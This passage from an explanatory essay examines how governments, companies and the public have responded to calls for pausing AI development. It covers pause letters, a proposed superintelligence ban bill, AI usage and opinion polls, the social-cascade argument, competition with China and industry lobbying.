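| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | 71,390 or 134,015, depending on the date | The leading companies continued to build more capable systems | Two members of Congress introduced a bill to ban superintelligence |
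| Employees' letter, July 2026 | More than 1,200 | The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI backed pacing | Some members of Congress called for a pause, but no federal law required one |

The pause letter did not bring about the pause it called for. In April 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, but he also criticised the letter and didn't present this as a response to it. Governments did more than companies, although they can't have been responding only to the letter. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nearly two years before the letter, and politicians were already paying attention to AI because of ChatGPT.

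The influence of the extinction statement is easier to trace. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address to the European Parliament in September 2023. The following May, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain limits. Each company would set its own limits and no authority could enforce them, so the promise was weaker than the agreement to pause that it resembles.

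The measures were also easy to reverse. President Trump cancelled the reporting order in January 2025, less than 15 months after President Biden signed it. TVW reports that Trump has since signed orders to limit state regulation of AI and chosen a voluntary arrangement in which intelligence agencies can examine new models before release.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, comes closest to what campaigners asked for. According to Common Dreams, it would prohibit superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a new cabinet-level agency. The bill came 11 months after the statement and two months after the employees' letter and the attack on Hugging Face, so it is hard to say which mattered most. Its sponsors were Democrats or allied with them,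 and Republicans then controlled Congress. After the November elections, Sanders urged the new Democratic majority to pursue the same aims.

### What has the public done?

Street protests about AI risk have been small. In June 2025, about 60 people protested outside Google DeepMind's London office, one of the largest such protests at the time. Campaigners held a March Against AI Extinction in London in November 2026, but Common Dreams mentions it without giving the attendance. Protests against data centres have probably involved many more people. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) describes how electricity prices, water use and jobs turned opinion against data centres, and Fortune (2025) reported a surge in projects that local opposition blocked or delayed.

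There are few reliable counts of letters to representatives, donations or boycotts over AI risk. 80,000 Hours argues that even a few letters can matter because congressional offices hear from almost nobody on most issues. It cites surveys in which over 90 per cent of congressional staff said a visit or personalised email from a constituent would help sway an undecided member. Staff have a reason to say this, since few would admit to ignoring voters, and members who have already decided are harder to sway. But the advice addresses response efficacy by giving worried people a reason to think a letter would be useful.

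Few people seem to have stopped using AI. Boudreau found that 55 per cent of Americans used AI tools at least once a week in September 2026, and 19 per cent used them several times a day. Over the previous nine months, favourable views of AI had fallen from 49 to 42 per cent and unfavourable views had risen from 41 to 51 per cent. At least 6 per cent of Americans (55 + 51 − 100) must therefore use AI at least weekly and view it unfavourably.

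Someone can fear AI and keep using a chatbot without contradicting herself. If she cancels her subscription, she makes almost no difference to the danger but may lose a tool that her colleagues still have. She could sensibly keep using it while voting for a law that slows everyone down.

### Is a social cascade under way?

In its December 2026 newsletter, 80,000 Hours claims that attitudes to AI have already gone through "a huge cascading shift" as more people have spoken up, and that the shift continues. It argues that people learn from others they trust which views are reasonable, so one person who talks frankly to her friends can affect many more people. The newsletter gives no data for the cascade, but some evidence is consistent with it. The share of Americans who named AI as a priority more than doubled in nine months, and several of the most powerful people in the industry began calling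 for restraint within a few months of one another.

Concern about AI can rise without people influencing each other, because they may all be reacting separately to the same news or electricity bills. Mamo, a Democratic adviser whom Mills quotes, heard voters complain less about any particular use of AI than about a world that seemed to be slipping out of their control. To find a cascade, researchers would need to follow the same people over time and see whether those whose friends spoke up became more worried than similar people whose friends did not. An experiment would be better, because worried people may choose worried friends.

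The newsletter also says that AI would have to become one of the country's top three priorities before the government took the strongest measures. In the Pew survey, it ranked only 11th of 16. But governments often pass smaller measures on issues that few voters rank highly, and independent safety tests might need far less attention.

### Other reasons for doing nothing

Besides waiting for others, another explanation for inaction is competition with China, which Trump has given as a reason to keep developing AI. Most Americans still prefer a careful approach when a poll question mentions China, so this argument probably explains the government's choices better than the public's. Some of Trump's supporters do agree with him. Among those who identify with his MAGA movement, 55 per cent wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on rules, and 27 per cent wanted a pause,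 according to a CNBC poll reported in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026).

People who want a pause reply that China could join it. 80,000 Hours suggests the United States could share evidence of the danger and offer concessions or threaten penalties, with sabotage as a last resort. It thinks a pause would be practical because only a few thousand experts can build the most advanced systems, and they depend on machines from a handful of factories. That makes a slowdown easier to enforce than a ban on something anyone can make at home. But China would still have to agree or yield to pressure, and sabotage could start a more dangerous conflict.

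Industry lobbying is another likely cause. Leading the Future, a political network whose backers include the OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, announced about $100 million in support when it launched in August 2025. Its affiliated groups helped candidates from both parties. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper has argued that business lobbies are most successful when voters aren't paying attention, which would make AI safety rules easier to block than data centres. The local votes fit his argument, but they don't test how well Leading the Future's money worked, because it was mainly trying to influence candidates.

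Some people do nothing to support a pause because they disagree with the warning or fear something else. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein told her followers that there is "no risk superintelligence is coming" and that the danger is the people who control the technology. A pause on more capable models would do little to limit surveillance that existing systems can carry out, so someone with her views has good reason to campaign for other measures. But disagreement can't explain why people who say they are seriously alarmed do so little.

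AI also helps people write, study and program, and supporters hope that more advanced systems will cure diseases. These benefits better explain why few people stop using AI than why some oppose a pause, because a pause would leave today's chatbots running. It would mainly hurt people who would have benefited from later systems, such as patients waiting for a treatment that AI might have helped find sooner.
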